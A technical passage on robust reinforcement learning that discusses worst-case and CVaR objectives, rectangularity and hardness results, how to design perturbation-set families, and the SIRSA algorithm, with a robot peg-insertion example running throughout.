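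Max-min return is the better criterion when a low return means something like a broken arm, because the operator presumably cares about the return itself, even if other policies would have done little better. Minimax regret is more sensible when no policy can do well in some contexts. If the set includes a robot too heavy for its motors to move, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so max-min cannot distinguish between policies. Every policy also has zero regret on that robot, so minimax regret still compares them on the robots that can move. However, computing regret requires the best achievable return in every context, which usually means training another policy to estimate it.

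The union argument also applies to regret, because the largest regret over all the sets is the largest regret over their union. An uninformed policy therefore still faces a single problem on a single set, though a different problem from max-min. The individual sets matter again if the policy is compared with the best worst-case return available on each set, rather than the best return in each context. With the original payoffs, those benchmarks are 40 for A and 25 for B. Always going far falls short by 15 on A, and always going near falls short by 25 on B. Going near three times out of eight falls short by about 9.4 on both, which is the best an uninformed policy can do on this measure. A policy that knows its set has no shortfall on either.

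### What a policy with memory can work out for itself

So far the uninformed policy has had only one decision to make. A policy that remembers its earlier observations may be able to infer which contexts it could be in, and being told which contexts are possible then helps it less.

In one of Steimle's examples, an agent reaches a fork where one branch gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Which of two models is true determines both the rewarded branch and which of two states the agent passes through on the way to the fork. A policy that remembers this state always takes the rewarded branch and earns 1, as much as it would if it knew the model. A policy that uses only the current state has to commit to one branch in advance, so it averages one half if the models are equally likely.

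More often the information costs something. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one model the first action leads to a state that pays 1 and the second to a state that pays 0; in the other model it is the reverse. After each choice the agent returns to where it started. Without memory, the best policy in the worst case is to toss a coin every time. With memory, it is enough to toss the coin once and see what happens, then stick to the action that pays. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are:

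| Policy | Formula | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, not told the model | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$ | 2.37 |
| Memory, not told the model | $\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$ | 4.29 |
| Told the model | $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$ | 4.74 |

A policy without memory gains 2.37 from being told which perturbation set it faces. A policy with memory gains only 0.45, because without being told it has to guess only on its first choice.

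An arm with memory gains little from being told the possible step sizes. Memory does not help it choose a box, however, because it learns the peg's size too late, so knowing the set keeps its full value of 7.5 for that choice. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, SIRSA, therefore gives the policy a set and also narrows the set as the episode goes on.

Bordais and Raskin study MDPs with several possible hidden environments. They note that the agent's uncertainty about which one it is in never grows on average, because the environment does not change. A peg that wore down during the job would break this assumption of a fixed context.

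The context is also easier to learn than the set. Suppose the arm has handled ten small pegs in ten episodes. Set B contains both small and large pegs, so these observations do not rule it out, although they would be very unlikely if B had equal numbers of each and the pegs were drawn at random. A policy that has to guarantee its worst case must therefore still prepare for a large peg. Only outside information, such as the operator's description of the job, can rule out B.

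### Why unions defeat the standard recursion

The robust recursion of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui relies on rectangularity, which comes in stronger and weaker forms. Call a complete assignment of transition probabilities a model, written $P$. A set of models $\mathcal{P}$ is $s$-rectangular if it is a product of one set per state:

$$\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{P}_{s_1} \times \mathcal{P}_{s_2} \times \dots$$

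An uncertainty set is $sa$-rectangular if it is a product of one set per pair of state and action, which gives nature more freedom than $s$-rectangularity does. Grand-Clément's test for $s$-rectangularity combines any two models in the set by using one model's probabilities in some states and the other's in the rest. If the result is always in the set, the set is $s$-rectangular.

A union of two sets easily fails this test. Suppose a robot has to cross gravel and then climb a ramp. In one model it fails on the gravel with probability 0.1 and on the ramp with probability 0.9. In the other model the numbers are reversed. Either way, the chance of getting through both is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so that is the true worst case. The recursion starts at the ramp and picks the worst failure chance there, 0.9. Then it moves back to the gravel and picks 0.9 again, which leaves a survival chance of

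$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

No model in the union has both of these failure chances. The recursion solves the problem for the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the union, and its answer is nine times too pessimistic. If another route succeeds 5% of the time, the robot should take the gravel and the ramp, but the recursion's answer would lead it to take the other route.

Taking the union causes this error even when each set is rectangular. Suppose we replace the two models with two sets of models, one allowing failure chances of up to 0.1 on the gravel and up to 0.9 on the ramp, and the other allowing the reverse. Both sets are rectangular, and the recursion gives the correct worst case of 0.09 for each. For their union it again gives 0.01, although the true worst case is still 0.09. A set-conditioned policy avoids this problem because it plans for one set at a time.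 This advantage is limited because a set of contexts, such as a range of peg sizes, is rarely rectangular.

Filling the gaps between a union's members also changes the problem. Grand-Clément's agent with two actions faces uncertainty in only one state, so its two models do form an $s$-rectangular set. But the set is not convex, because it omits the mixtures of the two models. Adding all the mixtures lets nature choose the one in which both actions lead to the rewarding state half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and every policy earns 2.37.

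The harm done by the rectangular hull in practice depends on the problem. Steimle tested it on machine maintenance and the treatment of cardiovascular disease, and found that it can lead to overly aggressive action. The resulting policy could do worse than one that planned for the average of the models. Researchers have proposed weaker conditions than $sa$-rectangularity, such as $r$-rectangularity, in which a limited number of shared factors drive the transitions. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that a policy's worst-case cost can still be computed efficiently under these conditions. General sets are less promising, because Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is in some sense the weakest assumption under which dynamic programming works.

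### How hard the exact problem is

Without rectangularity, solving the problem exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved this in a paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and they also proved that the best policy may need memory. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, even approximating a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard.

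Even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard when the set is not rectangular. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, in which the agent has no choices. A walker moves between towns connected by roads and earns 1 whenever it is at home. Nature chooses the probabilities of the walker's moves, but the probabilities of entering each town must also add up to one. This rule ties the towns together, so the set is not rectangular. To minimize the return, nature must keep the walker away from home as long as possible, and the longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other town exactly once. Finding the worst-case return therefore also determines whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

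*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the policy with the best worst case can be hard even with only two models. In Li's example, the agent makes a series of two-way choices, each of which assigns a given cost to one model or the other. The worst case is the larger of the two totals, so the best policy divides the costs as evenly as possible. Deciding whether a perfectly even division exists is NP-hard, although any particular division is easy to check.

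This construction applies only to deterministic, memoryless policies. An agent that tosses a coin at every step divides the costs evenly in expectation. For randomized policies, Li constructs another two-model example, in which the objective has a local optimum with a cost of 0 although the best policy has a cost of −1. A method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck there. With a single model, no such inferior local optimum exists. This second example is probably more relevant to deep reinforcement learning, which improves randomized policies in small steps. Finding the best randomized, memoryless policy is also NP-hard if the number of models can grow.

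Averaging over sets does not make the problem easy either. In *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) show that the problem is at least NP-hard when each set contains a single model and the policy, which does not know the model, maximizes a weighted average of its returns. In Steimle's thesis, the NP-hardness result is for policies without memory. Allowing memory can raise the return but makes the problem PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder still. When each set contains a single model, telling the policy which model it faces removes the difficulty, because each model on its own is an ordinary MDP. With larger sets, telling the policy which set it faces leaves one robust problem per set, and each of those can be NP-hard.

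These results concern the hardest instances, and small problems can be manageable. Steimle generated 240 machine-maintenance problems with six states, three actions and between 10 and 30 models. A purpose-built search method solved 235 of them almost exactly within five minutes each, while two standard optimization methods solved none. The benefit over planning for the average model was modest, averaging 3.7% with the 10 most dissimilar models and close to zero when the models were similar. A robot arm with continuous joint angles and a continuous range of contexts is far beyond such methods. Xie and colleagues instead estimate CVaR from 50 sampled contexts and improve a neural network by gradient steps. The equality between one set-conditioned policy and many separate ones therefore applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

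## Choosing the sets to train on

The multi-set objective averages over a distribution of perturbation sets, which the designer has to supply. The designer must decide which parameters vary, what shape and size the sets have, how many to draw, and how often to train on each. The designer also has to check that the task remains possible in every set.

### Parameters, shapes and widths

Xie and colleagues built a family of perturbation sets for each of four simulated tasks. The tasks use the peg-inserting arm, a point mass that steers around a roundabout, a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, and a two-legged runner called half-cheetah.

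| Task | What varies, and its range | Sets | Contexts per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Obstacle size (0.025 to 0.075), velocity (0.06 to 0.1) | 20 | 3 |
| Minitaur | Torso mass and leg mass (−0.2 to 0.2), failure rate of a leg (0 to 1) | 80 | 10 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso mass (−0.5 to 0.5), joint friction (0.1 to 0.9), failure rate of a joint (0 to 1) | 80 | 10 |
| Peg insertion | Step size (0.5 to 1.5), peg size (0.0125 to 0.0225) | 80 | 10 |

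The masses can be negative, so they are presumably changes relative to the standard robot.

A parameter is worth varying if it changes what the policy ought to do. The point mass, for example, should pass close to a small obstacle but swing wide of a large one. In the Minitaur task, by contrast, all the methods that Xie and colleagues compared scored about equally well, and they suggest that awareness of the context matters less there. The family should also include something the policy cannot identify in time, such as the size of a peg or of an obstacle that is costly to touch, since otherwise the policy would have little use for a set. (A family can also mix kinds of perturbation, such as masses and sensor noise, but then the designer has to choose among the kinds during training.)

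Each set has a center $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, both of which are lists with one number per parameter. An operator who knows the pegs but not the controller would give a small width for peg size and a large one for step size. Xie and colleagues call the shape an $\ell_1$ ball. With a separate width for each parameter, a context $c$ belongs to such a set if

$$\sum_i \frac{|c_i - \mu_i|}{\sigma_i} \le 1$$

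For two parameters this is a diamond. A box would limit each deviation separately, so it would also contain the corners, where every parameter is at an extreme. With $d$ parameters the diamond has only $1/d!$ of the box's volume, which is half for two parameters and one part in 40,320 for eight. Choosing the diamond therefore amounts to assuming that several parameters are rarely far off at once. (When Xie and colleagues test misspecified sets, they measure from the corners of a box, so their training sets may in fact be boxes.)

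The widths of the sets determine whether the best behavior differs between them. Suppose the near hole fits pegs up to 0.0175, the middle of the range, and the designer draws 80 centers evenly across the range. If $\sigma$ for peg size is 0.001, about 32 of the sets contain only pegs that fit. At 0.004 about 8 do, and at 0.005 none do. The far box is then the safe choice in every set, so the policy gains nothing by using its description of the set. If the widths are close to zero, each set contains practically one context, and the policy never learns to be cautious. A useful family therefore mixes widths, including intermediate ones if an operator wants to select a level of robustness at deployment. Xie and colleagues report how many sets they used but not how they chose the widths.

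### Why coverage thins

Drawing 80 sets with 10 contexts each gives 800 contexts. These are as dense as a grid with about 28 values per parameter when there are two parameters, but only 2.3 when there are eight. Matching the two-parameter density with eight parameters would take about 380 billion contexts.

Half-cheetah has eight parameters, which are mass, friction and a separate failure rate for each of its six joints. But only one joint fails in any given task, so the roughly 133 contexts available for each joint have to cover only mass, friction and that joint's failure rate, or about five values per parameter. Restricting the family to plausible combinations is a far more efficient way to improve coverage than drawing more contexts.

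Perturbation sets are harder to cover than contexts because they take more numbers to describe. A set for the peg task takes four numbers (two centers and two widths), so a grid of 80 sets would have only about three values for each number. The policy has to interpolate between the sets it trains on.

A few contexts per set can also miss the ones that matter most. If ten contexts are drawn at random, there is a 60% chance that none of them is in the worst 5% of the set. With three contexts, the chance is 86%. Xie and colleagues sample 50 contexts from the set to estimate CVaR, but they use a learned network to predict the returns. This network has to generalize from the 800 contexts the robot has experienced to those it hasn't.

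Generalization of this kind works best if similar contexts give similar returns. *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) explicitly assumes that, for a fixed policy, the difference in expected return between two contexts is at most a constant times the distance between them. This justifies dividing each parameter's range into bins and treating all contexts in a bin alike. The assumption is reasonable for a robot's mass, but it fails at the largest peg size that fits the near hole, where a tiny increase in size turns success into failure. A designer who knows of such a threshold should place more sets around it.

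### Weighting the sets

Because a real network shares its weights among all the sets, the designer also has to decide how often to train on each one. The simplest choice is to sample them uniformly. Xu and colleagues argue that this wastes effort because the hardest contexts give the policy no useful learning signal early in training.

Active Dynamics Preference chooses single contexts from one range. It draws a batch of candidates and scores each by the value network's error in predicting returns on recent visits to that context's bin. Large errors suggest that the policy still has something to learn there. A second score favors bins that training has rarely visited, so that the policy does not overfit to a few contexts. The method trains on the candidates with the best weighted combination of the two scores. It switches between two weightings, favoring whichever has tended to raise the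 return in separate validation environments.

Xu and colleagues report that their method was more robust than several others on four simulated walking and running tasks. The same scores could be computed for whole sets, though each set would need several contexts for its score to be informative. The weights would also change the objective, since a rarely selected set counts for less in the average.

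### From hand-picked values to the policy's own weaknesses

In 2019 Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that practitioners commonly choose the set by hand, since they often know their systems well. For the pole-balancing task, they trained with poles 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 meters long and tested with poles of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 meters. They also tried larger sets, which gave similar results, and settled on three poles to save computation.

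They then varied the longest training pole while keeping the test lengths the same. Performance was near its best when the longest pole was close to the test range. It dropped when they lengthened this pole to 3.5 meters. They suggest this was probably because the policy had to handle lengths far from those in the test. The robust policy still did much better than the non-robust one. A well-chosen set of three can therefore make a policy much more robust, but how well it works depends on how well the designer guesses the test range.

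Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, let the policy's value function determine the shape of the set. For each state and action in the training data, their method:

1. samples a next state from the nominal model;
2. computes the value of that state;
3. calculates how fast this value changes with each parameter of the model;
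4. scales these rates so that their squares sum to one;
5. builds an ellipse around the nominal parameters, with each half-axis proportional to the corresponding rate.

The set is widest in the directions where a change in the physics affects the value most. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, a particle is 4 units from its target horizontally and 3 vertically, and two friction parameters scale its movement in the two directions. They give the ellipse half-axes of 0.8 for horizontal friction and 0.6 for vertical friction, whereas a standard circular set would allow 1 in both. (Following the five steps exactly gives about 0.87 and 0.49, a thinner ellipse with the same long axis.)

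The algorithm subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value instead of searching this ellipse for the worst parameters. The penalty grows with the size of the ellipse and the sensitivity of the value to the parameters, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the method an Uncertainty Set Regularizer. The robot trains only in the nominal environment, so nobody has to list ranges for mass or friction. However, the method builds a new ellipse for every state and action, so it does not represent a hidden context that stays fixed for the whole episode.

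Zhang and colleagues tested their policies by changing one physical parameter at a time and averaging the return over its range. They ranked six methods on each parameter and averaged the ranks over four parameters per task:

| Task | Value-shaped set | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Two-legged walker, standing | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1.25 | 3.0 |

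The value-shaped set has the best average rank in all three tasks, but its lead on the standing walker is negligible. The ordinary policy, which had no robust training, came second on that task and did better when joint damping changed (607 against 515, with large variation between runs). The method also helped on a real four-legged robot. In 50 trials per method, the robust policy stood up about as well as in simulation, while the ordinary one failed to reach a standing position. In the walking task, the ordinary policy hardly moved its legs, while the robust one moved but did much worse than in simulation.

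The method in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) starts from a trained policy and measures how much observation error it can tolerate. The usual set allows the same maximum error in every sensor reading, but a policy can be far more sensitive to errors in some readings than in others. In a test on a simulated one-legged hopper, adding 0.4 to the torso's angle left the total reward at about 3,580, slightly above its normal 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angular velocity cut the reward to 415.

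The method therefore gives each reading $i$ its own error range $r_i(s)$, which also depends on the state $s$, because a robot about to fall tolerates less than a stable one. It looks for the largest ranges whose worst errors cost no more than a chosen amount $\beta$:

$$\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\nu}\,\big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)\big] \le \beta$$

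Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's normal discounted return and $J(\pi_\nu)$ its return when an adversary $\nu$ distorts the readings within their ranges. The exact problem is intractable, partly because wrong readings lead the robot into different states. The paper approximates the loss near each normally visited state and adds a penalty for errors that change the policy's behavior a lot. When no range reaches its upper or lower limit, the solution is

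$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{m_i(s)}$$

where $g_i$ measures how quickly a small error in reading $i$ starts to cost reward, and $m_i$ how steeply that cost grows. The constant $\kappa$ is the same for all readings and rises with $\beta$.

The experiments cover three simulated robots, four training algorithms and four kinds of attack. With uniform ranges of 0.1 on half-cheetah, the most damaging attack reduced an ordinary policy's discounted return of 421.5 by 253.5, but reduced the 349.4 return of a policy trained to resist sensor errors by only 1.4. The same range can thus allow far more damage to one policy than to another. With non-uniform ranges and a tolerance of $\beta = 20$, the two losses were 17.2 and 4.2. The worst loss stayed within $\beta$ in 77% of the 48 combinations of robot, algorithm and tolerance. Some losses were well above it, including a loss of 128 on the hopper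 at a tolerance of 40.

The tolerance also applies to discounted return, which gives little weight to later rewards. With a tolerance of 40, one hopper policy lost only 21.7 in discounted return, but its undiscounted reward per episode fell by half, from 3,358 to 1,663.

Zhang and colleagues widen the range of a parameter to which the value is sensitive, so training concentrates on the policy's weak points. The 2026 method narrows the range of a sensitive reading, because even a small error there causes the full tolerated loss. Training on its sets could therefore expose the policy to smaller perturbations where it is weakest. The paper uses the sets only for evaluation and leaves open how they would affect training, though it warns that the estimates behind them may be unreliable early in training. Neither method produces a family of sets as it stands, but a designer could create one by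 varying $\beta$ or the size of the ellipse.

### Keeping the task solvable

Xie and colleagues made sure the peg task always has a solution, since every peg fits in the far box. In their half-cheetah task, one joint can fail completely, but the other five still work. If the designer let all six failure rates vary freely, the family would include a robot that doesn't respond to any command.

An adversary can also make a task hopeless. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from severe disturbances on open ground, but on the bridge they make crossing virtually impossible, however long it trains. If every action ends in the same failure, the returns no longer show which action is better. But an attack weak enough to let the agent cross the bridge teaches it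 little on open ground.

Schott and colleagues therefore limit the damage an attack may do, whatever its physical strength. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q_{\text{normal}}$ be the best achievable return without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the worst attack in the set. An allowed attack has to leave at least a fraction $f$ of the gap between them within reach:

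$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + f\,\big[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

They write the fraction $f$ as $\alpha$, but it is unrelated to the CVaR level. If the agent can normally earn 100 and the worst attack reduces this to 20, then at $f = 0.6$ an attack must leave the agent able to earn at least 68. In a small grid world, planning with this limit at $f = 0.3$ reached the goal, whereas ordinary robust planning was so cautious that it avoided the path there.

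In deep reinforcement learning, the best achievable returns are unknown, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the current policy in place of the best policy. A network predicts the copy's return at different attack strengths. At each step, the method tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the strongest that satisfies the inequality. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it, so that the network also learns to predict returns under stronger attacks.

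Schott and colleagues used this method to fine-tune a trained half-cheetah policy against distorted observations. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength but not at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the strength uniformly at random made policies robust to a wider range of strengths, and the reward-preserving method at $f = 0.6$ did better still, both with and without attacks. They tested only one robot, with three random seeds per setting, and left attacks on the dynamics to future work.

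Even when the damage is limited, the set must be chosen sensibly. If the set is so large that the worst attack removes all reward everywhere, the limit preserves the original ranking of the actions. The agent can then learn to recover from disturbances, but training does not favor a safer route over a riskier one that normally yields more reward.

### Signs of a badly chosen family

If a trained policy behaves the same whatever set it receives, the sets in the family may all require the same behavior. This can happen even when their centers and widths are quite different, for example if every set contains a peg too large for the near hole. To check, a designer can train separate policies on two very different sets and compare them. If these policies also behave alike, the sets don't require different behavior, but if they differ, the problem is probably in how the original policy was trained.

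Impossible contexts show up as scores that stay at the same low level throughout training. Under CVaR, even a modest share of them does harm. If 10% of the contexts in a set are impossible and $\alpha$ is 0.25, they make up two fifths of the contexts that count toward the score, and no change to the policy can improve the results on them. Once their share reaches 25%, they fill the worst quarter, and every policy gets the same score on that set. If failure brings large negative rewards, errors in estimating them can also swamp the signal from the sets where the policy could improve. Training an ordinary policy on the most extreme context alone is a check that takes little compute. If the policy earns no reward there, the context probably doesn't belong in the family.

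A family can also be too narrow for the sets used later. Even if a new set's center lies inside the training range, the set may be wider than any in training, or it may combine a wide range for one parameter with a narrow range for another in a way that training did not include. Xie and colleagues center their test sets on contexts absent from training, which mainly tests whether the policy can interpolate. They also tried the widest possible set on half-cheetah, where policies trained on many sets did about as well overall as those trained on the full range alone. Neither test covers parameter values beyond the ranges in the table, such as a peg larger than 0.0225.

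## Training a policy that is told its set and narrows it from experience

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, SIRSA (System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation), uses a group of neural networks to narrow the policy's perturbation set, and the policy acts cautiously given the perturbations that remain.

### Why identifying the context is not enough

SIRSA builds on the older idea of estimating the hidden context from recent motion and giving the estimate to the policy. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) trains such a system in two parts. During training, a "universal policy" receives the true physical parameters along with the state, so it can learn a different behavior for each value. A separate network, the identifier, learns to predict those parameters from the current state and the last three time steps. After training, the policy receives the identifier's prediction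 instead of the true values.

The first version worked poorly because all of the identifier's training data came from a policy that acted on the true parameters. The data did not include the odd movements that follow from a wrong estimate, so one error led to more. Yu and colleagues fixed this by collecting new runs in which the policy acted on the identifier's own predictions. On four simulated tasks, including throwing a block of unknown mass and hopping on a floor of unknown friction, three to five rounds were enough for the combined system to perform nearly as well as a policy that received the true parameters. When a pole was longer and heavier than any in training, the policy performed better with the estimated parameters than with the true ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the identifier may have learned to switch between behaviors the policy already had.

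Each of these parameters affects the robot's motion almost immediately, as does the step size of the peg-inserting arm. The peg's size does not, but an identifier must still output some number for it, and the policy then acts as if that number were correct.

Xie and colleagues call a context $c$ non-identifiable from the history so far if some other context $c' \neq c$ would have produced the same histories with the same probabilities, so that $P^{c,\pi}(h_{:t}) = P^{c',\pi}(h_{:t})$, where $h_{:t}$ is the history up to time $t$. Whether a context is identifiable therefore depends on the policy $\pi$ as well as the time. A policy that moves the arm to the near box reveals whether the peg fits the small hole, while one that moves it to the far box reveals nothing about the peg's size, because every peg fits there.

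This idea comes from earlier work on learning from recorded data. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) uses the term MDP ambiguity for cases where it may be impossible to tell which task the recordings came from. It proposes recording every task with the same random mix of policies. That helps when the ambiguity comes from how the data was recorded, but the arm's problem is that its only episode is too short.

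Not every gap in the agent's knowledge matters. To measure which ones do, Xie and colleagues define the worst-case gap of a context $c$:

$$D(c) = \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} \left[ G^{c}_{\pi^*(c)} - G^{c}_{\pi^*(c')} \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}'$ contains the contexts that the agent cannot distinguish from $c$, and $\pi^*(c')$ is the best policy for $c'$. A context is critical if its gap is large. With the payoffs used earlier (40 or 0 in the near box, 25 in the far one), the gap is 25 for a large peg and 15 for a small one. Confusing two small pegs does not reduce the payoff, since both fit the near hole.

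The history in this definition has to end before the arm reaches a box. If it included the attempt at the near hole, the agent could tell a small peg from a large one, and the formula would give the small peg a gap of zero even though the agent learned the peg's size too late to use it.

### How SIRSA updates its set and its policy

SIRSA starts from the center $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ of the initial set and repeats the following loop at every time step:

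1. The policy receives the state and the current set, and chooses an action.
2. Each of four networks receives the current set and the recent history, and predicts the context.
3. The mean of the four predictions becomes the center of the new set, and their standard deviation becomes its width.
4. The new set replaces the old one.

If $f_j$ is the prediction of network $j$ and $B$ is the number of networks, the update is

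$$\mu' = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} f_j(\mu,\sigma,h), \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \big(f_j(\mu,\sigma,h) - \mu'\big)^2}$$

The networks share the same design but have separate weights. Each is trained to minimize its squared error against the true context, $(f_j(\mu,\sigma,h) - c)^2$, which is available from the simulator during training. In principle, the networks' estimates agree for parameters that can be inferred from the history, so the set narrows in those directions, and differ for the rest. SIRSA also collects its training runs with the inferred sets, so the data include the consequences of wrong estimates from the beginning, whereas Yu and colleagues had to add such data later.

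According to the paper's main text, the networks receive the set and several past transitions, but the appendix lists only a single transition (a state, an action and the next state). One transition is enough to infer the arm's step size. But if the networks do not receive the set, the first update discards everything the operator said about the peg, and the best guess for its size becomes the average over all training jobs. Only the main text's version fits the method's purpose.

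Training SIRSA's policy requires an estimate of how well an action would turn out in each context of the set. Rajeswaran and colleagues got this estimate by running the simulator in every sampled context. SIRSA instead trains a critic, $Q(s,a,c)$, a network that predicts the future return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the context is $c$. The critic learns from the true contexts of the training environments and can then score any other context without a new simulation. Because it predicts an expected return, one unlucky run is less likely to place a context among the worst.

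For each state in a training batch, the critic scores the policy's action in the $N = 50$ sampled contexts. SIRSA then adjusts the policy's weights $\phi$ along the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ \frac{1}{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} \nabla_a Q(s,a,c_{[i]}) \; \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(a \mid s, \Xi) \right]$$

where $c_{[i]}$ is the context with the $i$-th lowest score. The factor $\nabla_a Q$ gives the change in the action that would raise the predicted return, and $\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi$ gives the change in the weights that would produce it. Contexts outside the worst fraction $\alpha$ have no influence. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the policy learns from 25 of the 50 contexts, and at $\alpha = 0.25$ from 12.

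This differs slightly from the multi-set objective, which ranks contexts once, by their return over a whole episode, whereas SIRSA ranks them again at every state. A heavy robot might be the worst case at the start of a run, when it has to accelerate, and a robot with a failing joint might be the worst case later. The policy then prepares for both in turn, although there may be no single context that is that bad throughout. The standard robust recursion is overly pessimistic for a similar reason.

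### One update with numbers

Suppose the operator says that the peg measures between 14 and 20 (in thousandths of the simulator's units) and the step size is between 0.6 and 1.4. The near hole takes pegs up to 17.5. After a few movements, the four networks predict:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
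| Peg size | 14.5 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 | 1.80 |

The new set contains step sizes within 0.014 of 0.80 and peg sizes within 1.80 of 17.0. The arm has almost identified its step size, but the peg size could still be anywhere from 15.2 to 18.8.

SIRSA now samples contexts from this set. With five instead of 50, the critic might give these values for moving toward each box (the step sizes are all so close to 0.80 that they can be left out):

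| Sampled peg size | Q toward the near box | Q toward the far box |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9 | 40 | 25 |
| 16.4 | 38 | 23 |
| 16.9 | 41 | 26 |
| 17.3 | 39 | 24 |
| 18.4 | 0 | 25 |
| Average | 31.6 | 24.6 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ | 19 | 23.5 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR is the average of the lowest two of the five values. For the near box these are 0 and 38, which average 19, and for the far box they are 23 and 24, which average 23.5. A policy that maximizes CVaR at this level therefore goes to the far box, while one that maximizes the average of all five values would go to the near box. Because the arm's commands are continuous, SIRSA adjusts the current command in the direction that raises the average over the lowest-valued contexts, rather than comparing two fixed options. If the arm is heading for the near box, the large peg has half the weight in that adjustment, compared with a fifth under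 ordinary averaging.

### The training schedule

SIRSA begins with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that stores past transitions, learns a critic from them and trains the policy to choose actions with high predicted value while keeping some randomness. After a fixed number of iterations, Xie and colleagues replace SAC's policy objective with the CVaR gradient.

| Task | Ordinary SAC | CVaR training | Total |
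|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Minitaur | 150,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Peg insertion | 150,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 3 million |

They don't explain the warm-up, but it makes sense. An untrained critic ranks contexts more or less at random, so the half it ranks worst early in training may be no harder than the rest. And as Xu and colleagues argued about hard contexts, a policy that cannot yet do the task learns little from the cases in which it fails.

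The peg task gives no reward until the peg is in a hole, so Xie and colleagues first trained an agent for 300,000 steps on a version with more frequent rewards. They gave that agent's stored experience to SIRSA and to all the methods they compared with it. On Minitaur, where training the critic was unstable, they used eight critics and took the lower of the values from two chosen at random. The networks are small by current standards, with two layers of 64 units for the point mass and two of 256 for the other tasks.

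### Can the set shrink when the arm has learned nothing?

The worked example assumed that the four networks disagree about the peg. The way SIRSA trains these networks suggests that they may not, but Xie and colleagues did not measure this.

The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the contexts that are possible given the input. If pegs in the set are spread evenly from 14 to 20 and the history contains no information about size, that average is 17. Every well-trained network should therefore predict about 17, even though the peg could be any size from 14 to 20. If the four predictions are 16.9, 17.0, 17.0 and 17.1, their standard deviation is 0.07, so the new set runs from 16.93 to 17.07.

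In all 50 contexts that SIRSA samples from this set, the peg fits the near hole. The near box therefore gets a value of about 40 at every level of $\alpha$, and the policy goes there. But 42% of the actual pegs are too large for it. Going to the near box earns 23.3 on average and 0 in the worst case, while the far box would have earned 25 every time. Lowering $\alpha$ does not help, because the set no longer contains any bad cases for the policy to be cautious about.

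The cause is a mismatch between two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, splits the variance of an ensemble's prediction into the average of the members' predicted variances, which covers what the input leaves open, and the variance of their predicted means, which covers what the networks haven't learned. SIRSA's width includes only the disagreement between the means. More training reduces that disagreement, but it gives the arm no information about the peg's size.

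Experiments outside reinforcement learning show that the effect can be large. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained five networks by squared error on a standard regression dataset. They used the spread of the networks' predictions to build intervals that should have contained 80% of the test values but contained only 20%. If the errors follow a bell curve of constant width, the spread was about a fifth of what it should have been. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also warns that ensemble members that converge to similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

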